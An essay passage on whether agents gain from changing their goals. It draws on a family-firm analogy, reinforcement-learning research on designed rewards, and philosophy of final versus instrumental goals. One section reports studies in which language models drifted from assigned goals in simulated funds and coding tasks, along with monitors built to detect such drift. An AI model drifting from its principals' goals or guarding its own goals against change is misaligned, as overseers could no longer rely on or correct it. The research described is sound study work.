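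When the machines' payouts stayed the same, a standard algorithm scored 4,876, compared with 4,796 for the best agent with aspirations and 4,384 for the agent without them. This algorithm pursues the original reward, but it also tracks how much information it has about each machine and tries the ones it has the least information about. So it got the benefit of curiosity from a better method, without a different goal. It lost its lead when the payouts suddenly changed, which it was not designed to handle.

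A more sophisticated agent may also foresee that its standards will change. If a manager knows that a record year will make every later year feel like a failure, he may hold back some sales. Robson and Samuelson (2011) argue in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility* that foreseeing such adjustments can distort choices between the present and the future. They suggest that this may be why people choose based on satisfaction they expect but routinely don't get. In their model, the distortion is smaller when the satisfaction that guides choices differs from the satisfaction people later feel.

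### Whose goal has changed?

For a limited agent on its own, these results are an exception to the standard reply. Suppose two birds with the same poor model of the world both begin by wanting only worms. One guards this goal against any addition. The other doesn't, and a random change makes it want novelty too. The second bird will eat far more worms. The first would do just as well if it explored in the same way, but it can't work out that it should.

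The designer still needs to care about worms, because the researchers found the novelty bonus by counting them. If they had counted squares visited instead, they would have chosen a reward that led the bird to visit many squares but probably go hungry. All of these studies keep the standard for judging the agents fixed, so none of them can show that changing it would help.

Random drift would also find a helpful goal only by luck. The thirst penalty helped only within a narrow range, and the best reward for an agent that lives 25,000 steps is nearly the opposite of the best one for an agent that lives 26,000. The researchers found good rewards by testing thousands of candidates over whole simulated lives and keeping the best, which a family with one firm can't do. Copying a successful rival's goal is also risky, because the rival may have different weaknesses.

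Evolution is people's judge only in a metaphorical sense. It doesn't want anything, and someone who loves food has no reason to care about having more descendants just because loving food helped their ancestors have them. What a designer would consider a working goal can be a final goal for the person who has it. The foreman who hates rust may hate it for its own sake and not care about the cousins at all.

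This need not worry the Marshes as long as someone in the family still compares the foreman's work with what the cousins receive. The Pells' managers also had a working goal, growth, and for years it supported the family well. But by the 1970s nobody at the firm was checking whether it still did. The Marshes can employ a foreman who hates rust while the old machines are worth keeping, and replace him with someone less sentimental when it is time to scrap them. A single agent would have to pursue the working goal and also decide when to change it. Sorg's thesis includes a method for an agent to adjust its own reward as it learns.

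## Can a fixed-goal agent revise its own working goals?

The Marshes can divide the job between two people. The foreman hates rust. An aunt who keeps the accounts wants only what the founder wanted, and each winter she decides whether the firm still needs a foreman who hates rust. A single agent could be divided in the same way, with one part that keeps the final goal and uses it to revise the working goals, and another that follows those working goals from day to day.

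This would answer much of the evidence from limited agents. The simulated bird ate more worms when it also wanted novelty, but a researcher had to give it that want. If the bird could give itself the want, it would get the same benefit without its underlying goal drifting. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) describes an agent built this way. One part, the critic, receives the reward by which the designer judges success. It sets a different reward for the other part, the actor, which chooses what to do.

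### How an agent can adjust its own reward

*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) presents a way for an agent to revise its working goals within a single lifetime. A planner turns a reward into behaviour, so a small change in the reward slightly changes what the planner chooses, and the agent can learn from experience whether the change helped.

The agent's internal reward is a weighted sum of features:

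R = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …

For a bird, φ₁ might be whether it is eating a worm and φ₂ how long it has stayed away from a place. The weights θ determine how much it cares about each. At every step, the agent does the following:

1. It plans a fixed number of steps ahead, using its current reward and its model of the world.
2. It picks an action at random, with higher probabilities for actions that score better in the plan.
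3. It receives the designer's reward r, such as 1 for eating a worm and 0 for anything else.
4. It calculates how a small change in each weight would have changed the probability μ of the action it took. It adds the result to a fading record z of the same calculation for earlier actions.
5. It moves the weights in the direction of z, by an amount proportional to r.

The last two steps are:

z ← βz + ∇μ/μ

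θ ← θ + αrz

Here ∇μ measures how fast μ rises with each weight, β (between 0 and 1) sets how slowly the record fades, and α is a small learning rate.

Suppose a Marsh manager spends each day either visiting customers or tidying the workshop. He is indifferent at first, so he does each half the time. In a simple version of the method, ∇μ/μ for his liking for visits is 0.5 on days when he visits and −0.5 on days when he tidies. A visit earns the family £1 and a day of tidying earns 20p. If α is 0.1 and he ignores earlier days, each visit raises that liking by 0.05 and each day of tidying lowers it by 0.01. He gradually comes to enjoy visits, even if nobody in the firm knows why they make money.

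Sorg and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the weights settle, typically at a point where no small change would improve them. A large change might still help. For example, the fishing agent's best reward reversed when its life became slightly longer.

They tested the method on birds in the three corridors. Again, a bird that could plan all the way to any worm gained nothing from a different reward. All the other birds ate more when they could adjust their rewards, even those that didn't plan ahead at all.

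The researchers then gave the birds a false map that left out the walls between the corridors. Learning took more than ten times as long, and the birds that planned furthest ahead learned most slowly, but all the birds eventually ate about as much as possible. The birds had a separate weight for every combination of situation and action, and Sorg and colleagues proved that, for any false map, some setting of such weights can make up for it. With that many weights, though, the reward is closer to a list of what to do in each place than to a goal, and nobody could write such a list for a large world.

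The birds with the false map also did badly if they began by wanting only worms. They explored so poorly that they learned little about how to improve their reward, so the researchers started them with almost no preferences. An agent may therefore need some working goals other than its final goal before it can learn which working goals to adopt.

### A fixed rule can produce changing goals

In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) used a fixed rule to produce changing working goals. They trained a neural network to read an agent's whole history so far and produce an internal reward for its latest step. Each new agent began with random behaviour and learned to maximise these internal rewards. Over many lifetimes, the researchers adjusted the network so that agents would collect as much of the real reward as possible over their whole lives.

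In one world, the agent had to find a hidden spot that stayed in the same place throughout the agent's life. The network rewarded the agent for visiting new places until it found the spot, and then for going straight back there. Two standard curiosity bonuses kept rewarding agents for exploring after there was nothing left to find.

Another world contained three objects, A, B and C, which were initially worth 1, −0.5 and −1. The values of A and C swapped every 250 rounds in a life of 1,000 rounds. A few rounds before a swap, the network started to give negative rewards for going to the object that was currently best. This made the agent less committed to that object, and it recovered quickly after the swap. Agents that learned directly from the real reward took longer to recover.

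We can write the internal reward at time t as f(h), where h is the agent's history up to then. The function f never changes, but what it rewards changes because h keeps growing. Someone who watched the agent in rounds 200 and 300 would see it pursue A and then C, and might think its values had drifted.

The Marshes could write in their handbook that a new branch should care most about winning customers for its first three years, and about keeping them after that. An outsider couldn't tell this branch from a Pell branch that happened to drift from the first aim to the second at the same time. So if successful agents want different things at different times, that is only weak evidence that changing their final goals helped them.

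But the rule depends on the experience behind it. The network could prepare for the swaps because they came at the same points in every life. If the swaps had stopped, it would probably have kept discouraging agents from the best object for no reason.

Zheng and colleagues also tested a network that used the agent's history to choose its actions directly, without any internal reward. It did better than the learned rewards in the original worlds but performed badly when the researchers reversed the controls, so that left meant right and up meant down. The learned rewards still helped new agents, because they concerned where an agent should go, not which button it should press. Similarly, a family can leave its managers instructions if it knows exactly what they will face, but otherwise it may do better to leave them goals.

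### Which added rewards are safe?

An agent that changes its own reward might end up riding in circles like the simulated cyclist. Potential-based shaping prevents this, as Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved. Attach any number P(s) to each situation s. When the agent moves from s to s′, add

γP(s′) − P(s)

to its reward, where γ is the discount factor. The theorem states that this leaves the best policies unchanged, whatever P is.

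Suppose γ is 0.9, the workshop has a P of 0 and a customer's door has a P of 10. Walking to the door earns 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 points. Walking back earns 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 points, which are worth −9 at the start because they come one step later, so the round trip earns nothing. Over an endless life, all the bonuses cancel in this way except −P(s₀), where s₀ is the starting situation. The agent can't change where it started, so the bonuses can't make one policy better than another.

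Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other change to the original reward, except rescaling it, may make an inferior policy look best unless we know more about the task.

These bonuses are better described as beliefs than as goals. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with such bonuses learns exactly as it would without them if it started with suitable estimates of how good each situation is. Telling a new manager that the north of the county is promising has the same effect. His goals stay the same, and he will change his mind about the north if results there are poor.

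### Useful goals outside the safe class

Limited agents sometimes need more than a better first guess. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, point out that a bonus that depends only on where a plan starts and ends adds the same amount to any two plans of equal length with the same start and end. A general reward can also depend on the route.

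Suppose a Marsh manager can double the workshop in five years by either borrowing or saving. His forecasts leave out the chance that the bank will demand its money back early, so borrowing looks slightly better to him. Giving a low P to being in debt wouldn't change his mind. He would lose points when he took out the loan but get them back by the time he had repaid it, after allowing for discounting. A dislike of debt that subtracted a point for every year he owed money could make him save.

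If a planner's only weakness is that it can't look far enough ahead, P can correct this completely, but only if someone knows the true long-run value of each situation and sets P equal to it. Most practical planners also make other mistakes, for example because they examine only a sample of the possible futures. For such planners, Sorg and colleagues found that general rewards could do better than even the best choice of P.

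*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2025) extends the safe class by letting P depend on the agent's whole history, including what it has learned. Lidayan and colleagues prove that bonuses of this form never change which way of learning is best, and that no other form can guarantee this. They also consider ordinary training, where the agent is looking for a good policy in one task. They prove that if P has an upper limit and never falls, the best policy for the altered reward eventually becomes almost as good as the best policy for the real reward.

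In one example, only one of 100 levers pays out, and P is the number of different levers the agent has tried. The agent earns a bonus for each new lever it tries, so the bonuses stop after the hundredth. When the bonus was for varied behaviour instead, it never ran out, and the agent kept leaving the lever that pays out to pull others.

They also trained a simulated car to get out of a valley. It had to back up one slope to gather enough speed to climb the other. The bonus determined how well it learned:

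| Bonus | Result |
|---|---|
| The car's current distance from the bottom | It learned to avoid the goal and collect the bonus |
| The original safe form, with current distance as P | It learned no better than without a bonus |
| The new safe form, with the greatest distance so far as P | It learned to reach the goal sooner |

The second bonus may have failed because it penalised the car whenever it rolled back down, which the car had to do to gather speed. The third bonus depends on the car's past, so the 1999 theorem doesn't cover it.

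This extension still leaves out some useful working goals. The bird with hidden food needed its novelty bonus for life, so a bonus that ran out would have left it no better off. The new theorems concern the best policy or the best way of learning, and a limited agent may never achieve either. An agent that made only provably safe changes would therefore miss some improvements, while one that also made other changes would have to keep checking the results.

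### What the upper level costs

This checking uses computation that the agent could have spent on planning. Bratman and colleagues therefore distinguish "weak mitigation", where a better internal reward exists, from "strong mitigation", where finding it is worth the computation. When they gave one-level and two-level agents the same processing time for each decision, the two-level agents did better in several small worlds and in the board game Othello. They had designed the small worlds to show the effect, so this is evidence that an upper level can be worth the computation it uses, but not that it usually is.

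The rewards that Zheng and colleagues found took far more training to find. They ran 64 lifetimes in parallel and adjusted the network 200,000 times. In the world with the swapping objects, this comes to about 250 million steps of experience, while a single life lasted at most 10,000 steps. Even then, they couldn't calculate how the internal reward affected an agent's whole life, so they followed its effects through five rounds of learning and estimated the rest.

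An upper level also needs feedback on how well the agent is achieving its final goal. In the experiments by Sorg and colleagues, the weights didn't change when r was zero, so a bird that never found a worm would never learn to look for worms differently. Delay causes a similar problem. At 0.99, the largest β they tested, an action keeps 37% of its original weight in the record after 100 steps and about 0.004% after 1,000. The agent therefore gives almost no credit to a decision that takes 1,000 steps to produce a reward.

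At the Marsh firm, the full effects of today's decisions on the cousins may not be clear for fifty years. The aunt can't wait that long to judge the foreman, so the yearly dividend becomes her working goal. If the firm raised the dividend by selling the workshop roof, she would need someone else to tell her that the cousins were worse off. Adding another level above her would help only if that level had better information.

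She also has to leave a working goal in place long enough to see its effects. If she replaced the foreman every week, she would never find out whether hating rust was good for the machines. But the longer she leaves the goal in place, the more likely it is to become the firm's purpose, as growth did at the Pells' firm.

### When a working goal takes over

Researchers have started to look for this in language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which four models managed a simulated investment fund. The instructions gave each model a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News stories and emails then pressed it towards a competing goal, such as profit, without ordering it to switch. If a model put 80% of its budget into shares that suited its original goal without this pressure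 and 60% with it, its drift score was 0.2. The researchers averaged the scores over 20 pairs of runs.

After 30 simulated quarters, models given plain instructions scored from 0.51 to 0.93 when told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when told to minimise emissions. Telling the models emphatically to pursue only the assigned goal greatly reduced the drift in both cases.

In another version, more like the story of the Pells, the models had to pursue profit until the fund was large enough and then go back to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never put new money into the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters, though in the hardest runs it kept a few old shares that it should have sold. In general, the models drifted more by failing to sell old shares than by buying the wrong new ones.

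Arike and colleagues think the main cause was that the models imitated their own earlier behaviour. Replacing the profit-seeking phase with meaningless text of the same length mostly reduced the drift. When the researchers replaced only the models' past replies with nonsense, the models that had drifted most before also tended to do worst in this test. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, so the evidence is only suggestive. If the explanation is right, a working goal could take over through repetition, without the agent ever thinking it mattered for its own sake.

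*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed almost no drift under pressure alone. The researchers then let GPT-4o mini run the fund until it had drifted, and handed its records to a newer model. Several of the newer models continued to drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the fund experiments. After the longest handovers, most models could identify the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but they didn't sell the old shares. In a simulated emergency room, most of the newer models recovered fully, so the effect depends on the setting. A new Marsh manager could make the same mistake by running the firm the way the last manager did, even if he knew the founder's purpose.

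Both studies test whether models follow instructions, not whether they compete successfully. A fund that drifts from reducing emissions to making money gets a bad score, but it may end up richer than one that doesn't drift. To test the standard reply, researchers would have to let steady and drifting agents with equal abilities compete for the same resources. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, describes a test that measures business results by having models run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models usually made a profit, but every model sometimes fell into a loop of confused behaviour and rarely recovered. This shows that losing track of a task can ruin a business, but not how well an agent with coherent new goals would do.

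It can also be unclear which goal an agent has drifted from. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave models 12 programming tasks in a row. They told GPT-5 mini to make a payment program fast by skipping a security check, while comments in the code argued for security. By the ninth task, it was breaking the instruction in all ten runs. It rarely did so when the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured speed. The researchers conclude that security is a more strongly held value for this model. If so, the model may have been returning to a goal it had all along, and a fixed-goal agent could show the same measured drift.

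An upper level has the same difficulty deciding whether to step in. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that there is still no standard way to tell drift from acceptable adaptation. An agent that changes its priorities after new intelligence may look much like one that has misunderstood its orders.

Some designers put the upper level in a separate program. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a second agent that learns to detect and correct drift while the first agent is still working. This is hard because each step of a gradual drift can look reasonable. It is easier when the goal is a number. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to keep working until they had collected a set number of valid items. With a controller that tracked progress, agents succeeded in 69–78% of these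 tasks. In another kind of task, a controller that tracked the remaining work succeeded 25–50% of the time, while simpler controllers never finished. The Marsh aunt could use a controller like this to count saddles, but she would still have to judge whether the cousins were secure.

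## What if an agent's final goals exist only in its habits and heuristics?

The Marsh aunt can check the foreman's work because the founder's letters state a purpose that exists apart from anything the foreman does. Most people have no such record of their own goals. Any final goals they have must exist somewhere in their habits, rules of thumb, tastes and attachments.

The standard reply assumes an agent can change its strategy without changing its goals. If its goals exist only in its habits, changing a habit to keep up with a rival may also change what the agent cares about.

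### The hand stitcher

When the Marshes bought sewing machines, they laid off a hand stitcher called Amos Reed. He had taken up the trade at twelve because it paid better than farm work. His master made him redo every loose stitch, so he learned to pull his stitches tight. After a few years, a loose stitch bothered him even when nobody would see it, and by forty he was turning away customers who were in a hurry.

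A list of everything that guides Reed's choices would include "if a stitch is loose, pull it again" and "if a customer is in a hurry, tell him to come back on Friday", along with his pride in a straight seam. Nothing on the list would explain what the rest was for. Reed once did all of it to earn more than a farm hand, but he hasn't thought about that in years.

Now the Marshes offer to take Reed back to run a machine, which would mean he had to stop checking each stitch. This would only be a change of method for a Marsh, but Reed would be giving up something he wants, because he has no further purpose that the machine might serve better.

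It is hard to say what Reed must do to keep his goals fixed. If he wants a good living, he should take the job. If he wants to sew by hand, he should expect to be poor and look for the few customers who still pay for it. If he wants to do careful work, he could offer to inspect the machine's seams. Everything he did before the machines arrived is consistent with all three goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that when we call a system goal-directed, we are only saying how well a formal model fits it. If so, there may be no further fact about which of the three goals Reed had.

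Reed could also take the job and keep his habits. He could run the machine all day, dislike its seams, and sew by hand in the evening. Plenty of people spend decades in jobs they never come to love. Some other motive, such as fear of hunger, only has to be strong enough to get him to the factory. The danger is that after ten years at the machine, a loose stitch may no longer bother him.

Others refuse the job, like the coal miners in Douglas's *Resisting the great endarkenment* (2018) who resist retraining. She suspects that many people would have to change what they are to change what they do, and that few of them make that change. She admits that data is hard to find, because most of it tracks changes of job rather than occupation.

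In *On Goal-Models* (2026), the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggests a way to think about goals like Reed's. Economists usually represent a goal as a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a score. Ngo thinks an architect's goal of building a great cathedral is more like a detailed picture of how the cathedral should be. The architect may be unable to say how far a building falls short of this picture, or what chance of getting one cathedral would be as good as the certainty of getting another. But at each stage they can see which change would bring the building closer to the picture.

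A picture like this is of little help to someone far from the goal. Reed can't use his picture of a perfect seam to decide what to do after the saddle trade collapses. Ngo suggests that people make such choices by trying to stay true to their idea of who they are. If Reed thinks of himself as a careful man, inspecting seams will feel like a continuation of his old life. His self-image then guides him in some of the ways the founder's letters guide the Marshes, although it could change a little with each new job.

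### Are any goals really final?

Ngo has also argued that the distinction between instrumental goals and final goals, which writers on AI usually call "terminal", is confused. He asks us to imagine sorting genes into "instrumental" ones, which help an organism reproduce, and "terminal" ones, which reproduction serves to pass on. The genes that plants need to make chlorophyll would look terminal, because they rarely change while other genes evolve in ways that help to pass them on.

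Ngo thinks values develop much as genes do. No gene is terminal. The chlorophyll genes appeared early, and later genes evolved to work with them. Evolution could replace the chlorophyll genes in principle, but almost any replacement would break something that depends on them. Similarly, people start with a few early values and find strategies for achieving them. These strategies gradually become goals themselves, which lead to further strategies. We can then describe which goals have power over which others, and which are easiest to replace, without calling any of them final.

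This would undermine the plan of the Eudaimonians, who gather resources first and spend them on their original values later. In Ngo's view, gathering the resources also forms the values. He thinks this can be good, because the new goals may satisfy the original ones while going far beyond them. He also sees much room for an agent's goals to cooperate, especially by developing compromise goals that keep the most important parts of each.

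The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that goals are more like the staff of an organisation. A few founders hire people to help them, and those people hire others, until there are six layers of middle management. An agent can usually drop a subgoal that stops being useful, just as the founders can dismiss an employee. Some subgoals, like some employees, are harder to remove. The original goals may also fade away or be overridden in an open conflict with other goals. For example, a person who has valued honesty since childhood may decide that it was only ever a means to an end, and start lying for the greater good.

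Kokotajlo accepts much of Ngo's description of how values form but denies that this makes the result desirable. A small research charity that grows into a huge company will also develop new goals, such as profit, good publicity and large bonuses for its executives. Suppose its founders could press a button that, with no drawbacks, prevented this and ensured that the company would later spend everything on its original purpose. Kokotajlo thinks they should press it. If he is right, Ngo's account may fit agents as they are now, while Bostrom's describes what they would become if rational and capable enough.

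*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) challenges the idea that rational agents tend to preserve their goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue one of its goals. A founder who has stopped caring about his research isn't being irrational when he neglects it. But Kokotajlo's founders still have their original goals when they decide whether to press the button, and pressing it would serve those goals. The more serious gap in his argument is that pressing a real button would have drawbacks.

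Ngo's critics also questioned why an agent would need new goals. One pointed out that a new goal competes with every goal the agent already has. Ngo compared this to a company hiring new employees, which isn't purely bad for the existing ones. He assumes that an agent can't create a goal without making it final to some degree, just as a company can't hire people without giving them some influence over its culture. The critic accepted that creating new goals might be worthwhile if there were no other way to get the work done. But agents can often work out directly what a goal requires, at least in small cases, and it is unclear why they couldn't do the same for larger plans.

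The simulated birds suggest one reason, since a bird that couldn't plan far enough ahead ate more when it also wanted novelty. But a two-level agent can give itself such desires and keep the ability to remove them. Ngo's conclusion therefore holds only if this ability fails or if using it does more harm than good.

### Telling a means from an end

Another reply to Ngo is that instrumental goals still depend on beliefs in a way that final goals don't. We can use this to test Reed even though he has no written purpose. Suppose we convinced him that machine seams last longer. If he lost interest in sewing by hand, he had wanted hand stitching as a means. If he still wanted it just as much, it had become an end. If he wanted it somewhat less, it was partly a means and partly an end.

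Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are a Different and Friendlier Kind of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, describe another difference between instrumental and final goals. Suppose you want to bake a chocolate cake and care about nothing else. You don't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But if you still need cocoa powder, you have a reason to get it without destroying the oven, because you want the cocoa only for the cake. An instrumental goal therefore comes with a reason to leave other useful things alone, and a final goal may not.

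This difference matters when a strategy stops working. A February 2026 reply to Ngo gives the example of a person who wants caffeine and decides to get coffee. If the coffee machine is broken, they should be able to switch to tea without resistance from the part of them that was looking for coffee. The reply's preferred term for such a goal is "managed", and it treats management as a matter of degree. It also suggests that close management makes a goal less effective, because restrictions that prevent a few bad actions also rule out many good ones. Nobody has measured this effect for goals, though most people have seen it happen with employees.

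### The saddler who only sharpens his tools

A means that becomes an end can do a lot of damage even if the agent values it only slightly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) proves this for a simple model with three situations. The agent waits for an opportunity, passes through an unpleasant step, and then receives a large reward. It can stay at the unpleasant step as long as it likes.

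Suppose a saddler waits 98 days on average for an order. He then spends a day sharpening his tools, which is worth −1 point to him, and a day making the saddle, which is worth 200. Each round takes 100 days on average and earns 199 points, or about 2 a day.

Now suppose he comes to enjoy sharpening, so that each day of it feels like 10 points, a twentieth of what he gets from making a saddle. Sharpening his tools and then making the saddle gets him 210 points every 100 days, or 2.1 a day, while sharpening every day gets him 10 a day. So he never makes another saddle, and by his original standard he earns −1 a day, the worst possible result. For this to happen, a day of sharpening only has to feel like slightly more than 2 points, about 1% of a saddle.

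Marklund and colleagues define the mixture of means and ends as

(1 − β)r + βV

Here r is the true reward in each situation, and V measures how good the situation is for future rewards. β is above 0 if the agent treats future prospects as valuable in themselves. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any β above 0, however small, the agent gets stuck at the means if the final reward is large enough and the opportunities are rare enough.

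The result depends on the agent being able to repeat the means endlessly but reach the end only occasionally. Reed's love of tight stitches is safer, because he can't pull the same stitch forever and each one brings him closer to a finished saddle. The model also assumes that the agent calculates perfectly how to act on its distorted goal, whereas a real saddler would get bored or his wife would object to the lack of income.

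The same paper explains how means can turn into ends when one person learns from another. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may hate them and want to be healthy. Someone who only watches her choose can't tell which. Marklund and colleagues analyse a common method that AI researchers use to infer people's goals from their choices, which assumes that people choose for immediate reward when they may be thinking about the future. Under certain conditions, and with enough data, the method learns V in place of r, so it treats everything the person does for the sake of the future as something they enjoy.

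An apprentice could make the same mistake. If Reed's master waxed his thread because waxed thread sold well, but never said so, Reed may have learned that waxing thread was simply what a good saddler did. When agents pass on only their habits, each generation will therefore tend to turn means into ends, even if every apprentice copies his master faithfully.

### Do people have to learn what to want?

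The philosopher Elijah Millgram sees this openness as a strength. He thinks people can learn from experience that something is worth wanting, and that they would be helpless in new situations if they couldn't. He calls this kind of learning practical induction. *Elijah Millgram, Practical Induction*, Buckareff's review of Millgram's 1997 book, illustrates it with beer. Someone drinks several pints of Guinness and finds each of them worth drinking. They conclude that Guinness is worth drinking in general, and this guides what they order later.

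His target is instrumentalism, the view that people reason only about how to satisfy desires they already have. We can set out his argument like this:

1. People often enter new areas of activity, where their old desires are no longer a useful guide.
2. To act coherently there, they need some idea of what matters in the new area.
3. None of their existing desires is general enough to provide it.
4. They can't simply decide to have a new desire.
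5. So they have to learn from experience what matters.

The obvious objection is that the beer drinker already wanted a certain kind of beer, and only learned from experience to predict that Guinness would satisfy this desire. Millgram agrees that some cases work this way. But he argues that the objection works only if the person already has a suitable desire, and in a really new area they won't have one. Buckareff isn't sure that this answers the objection.

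The argument depends on its third premise, which is much more plausible for some agents than for others. The Marshes had never made car seats, but they already wanted to support the family, so they could judge whether car seats were worth making. They had to learn new facts and new standards of quality, but they didn't need a new final goal. Reed wanted tight stitches and not much else, so he may have nothing to guide him in a car factory. But he may also have a vague wish for satisfying work. If so, finding out that he enjoys inspecting seams helps him predict how to get something he already wanted.

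In the interview *Practical Rationality and Division of Labor*, Millgram says he became a philosopher because he thought philosophers solved problems permanently and then built on the solutions. He came to believe that there were no permanent solutions, but discovered that the work was enormously rewarding anyway because he understood the problems better. An instrumentalist could reply that he had wanted to understand them all along. Millgram could answer that he didn't know this until he tried, and that acting on his original desire would have meant quitting. The story fits both accounts, so it doesn't show which is right.

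Millgram argues more broadly that instrumentalism works for a migrating bird, because winter comes at the same time every year and evolution can equip the bird with a desire to fly south in autumn. People, however, are what he calls "serial hyperspecializers", who take up very narrow occupations and sometimes change them, as when a chemist ends up organising a factory floor. Natural selection couldn't have equipped people with the goals that either job requires, so they have to work them out as they go. Millgram writes elsewhere that people who move from one niche to another replace the standards that guided them in the old one with new ones.

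It doesn't follow that their final goals change. People could be born wanting food, company and respect, and learn which jobs provide them. The chemist's standards for a clean experiment may have been working goals, which she dropped when they no longer helped her. The argument shows that people need new goals of some kind when they change occupations. To show that these must be final, Millgram would have to rule out every more general goal that the new ones could serve.

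Douglas doubts that people change occupations as often as Millgram suggests. Academics rarely move far from the subject of their dissertation, and programmers who get promoted tend to manage other programmers. If she is right, Millgram's argument applies to fewer people than he thinks. But the miners who won't retrain are also a problem for the standard reply, because they don't change strategy either. An economy full of such people would have to adapt mostly by training the young for different work.

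### Changing a goal or filling it in

Besides keeping a goal or replacing it, an agent can make it more specific. In the interview, Millgram describes philosophers who start with a vague end and ask how to make it specific enough to act on. Henry Richardson has developed this idea at length. The Marsh founder wanted "a secure living" for his descendants, but he never decided whether this meant a pension, a house or a job in the firm. His grandchildren have to decide this before they can act on his purpose.

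A good test is whether the founder would have accepted the result as a version of what he wanted. He would have accepted a pension of a reasonable size, but not the largest factory in the county, because a factory could be large and still leave his family poor. The Pells' love of growth therefore fails the test, however gradually it developed.

Often several versions of a goal fit its purpose. The founder might have been equally happy with pensions or houses, in which case his purpose doesn't determine which his family should provide. This vagueness is an advantage in a competition, because the Marshes can choose whichever version leaves them the most money to invest, and no rival gains anything over them by drifting. Reed, too, could interpret "careful work" as inspecting seams if that was the best-paid kind he could find.

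Vagueness is less useful if each generation interprets the previous interpretation instead of the original goal. Suppose one generation interprets a secure living as a job in the firm, and the next interprets a job in the firm as a seat on its board. Each might accept its own change, even though the founder would have rejected the result. To avoid this, the Marshes have to compare every new version with the founder's own words, not only with the last version. Reed has no original to compare with, so he could end up far from where he started through steps that all seemed natural.

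Some philosophers give reasoning about ends a much larger role. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* mentions Aurel Kolnai and Bernard Williams, who held that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends, because working out the means is just finding out facts. The American philosopher John Dewey thought that people learn what an end is worth partly by learning what it takes to achieve it, rather than settling their ends first and only then looking for means. For example, a founder might want a secure living for his sons until he found that it meant sending them overseas at fourteen.

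A fixed-goal agent can learn this lesson too. The founder also wanted his sons near him, and he had never had to decide how much security he would give up for that. Once he knows the trade-off, he can decide. He can drop the plan without changing either goal, although someone who knew only that he wanted security might think he had changed his mind about what mattered.

### The dispute over wrapper minds

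If agents made of habits, like Reed, tend to develop an explicit goal as they become more capable, the standard reply will apply to advanced agents even if it doesn't apply to him. In online debates about AI, people call an agent a "wrapper mind" if it has one explicit, fixed goal and uses all its knowledge, skills and plans as tools to achieve it. They disagree about whether capable agents will generally become wrapper minds.

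One argument compares an agent whose goals keep shifting to Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon and then wants completely different things. Human Alice has a reason to chain up the werewolf, and the werewolf has a reason to prevent this. If each keeps undoing the other's work, both waste their efforts. They would do better to agree on a compromise and become a single agent that pursues it. Similarly, the earlier and later selves of an agent with shifting goals would all prefer stability, even though they disagree about which goals to make stable.

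If Alice and the werewolf merge, this endorsed goal change produces an agent with fixed goals. Reed might do something similar by deciding how much his pride in his work matters compared with feeding his family. But sceptics doubt that stable agents are always more powerful. An agent that pushes as hard as it can towards one precisely defined goal may make extreme choices that are terrible by any slightly different standard. If its definition of the goal was a little wrong, a more conflicted agent might have done better. Sceptics also point out that an agent's reason to protect a fixed goal doesn't explain how it came to have one.

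Another argument tries to explain this through training. Suppose an AI system has to win boat races in many unfamiliar settings. No fixed set of habits will cover them all, so it needs a way to invent new ones. Training rewards the system only for winning, so its ability to invent habits improves mainly when it uses that ability to win. If it tried to invent more elegant ways of turning in circles, training would not make it better at doing so. Over time, it should become a powerful planner that always plans for victory, or for something very close to it.

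The critics reply that a planner can be useful without being tied to one goal. Once the system knows that it needs a faster boat, thinking about the race only distracts it from building one. It would do better with a general ability to solve whatever problem it sets itself, and practice at building boats would also help it solve other problems. It might then become very capable while still choosing its problems based on a jumble of motives.

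Both sides expect capable agents to have general planning abilities, and the standard reply depends more on these abilities than on the agent having a single goal. If Reed could work out how to succeed in any trade, he could use this skill to earn a living at the factory and still care about tight stitches. His jumble of motives would handicap him only if it kept him from following his plan, or if following the plan changed those motives.

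An agent might also add a new value on purpose without giving up the old ones. Suppose someone has always followed rules such as "don't steal" and "be nice", and now has to choose between charities. The old rules don't help much, so they adopt the principle of doing as much good as possible. Taken literally, this principle might require stealing from the rich. They can restrict it to decisions about charity, revise it until it agrees with the old rules, or reject it. People who expect advanced AI systems to have many values think these systems might do something similar whenever they enter a new area. The agent's existing values control this kind of adaptation, but the agent has to predict what the new value would lead it to do.

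These claims still rest mostly on argument. The dispute is about agents more capable than any person. Whether their motives come to resemble those of a wrapper mind may depend on how people train them.

### Should an agent avoid new experiences?

If experience can change an agent's values without its permission, an agent that wants to protect them seems to have a reason to avoid new experiences. Some deeply religious people avoid learning things that might weaken their faith, and some donors give money away while they are young because they fear they will stop wanting to. An agent that doesn't mind changing can explore and learn more freely, so it may gain knowledge and power that a cautious one gives up.

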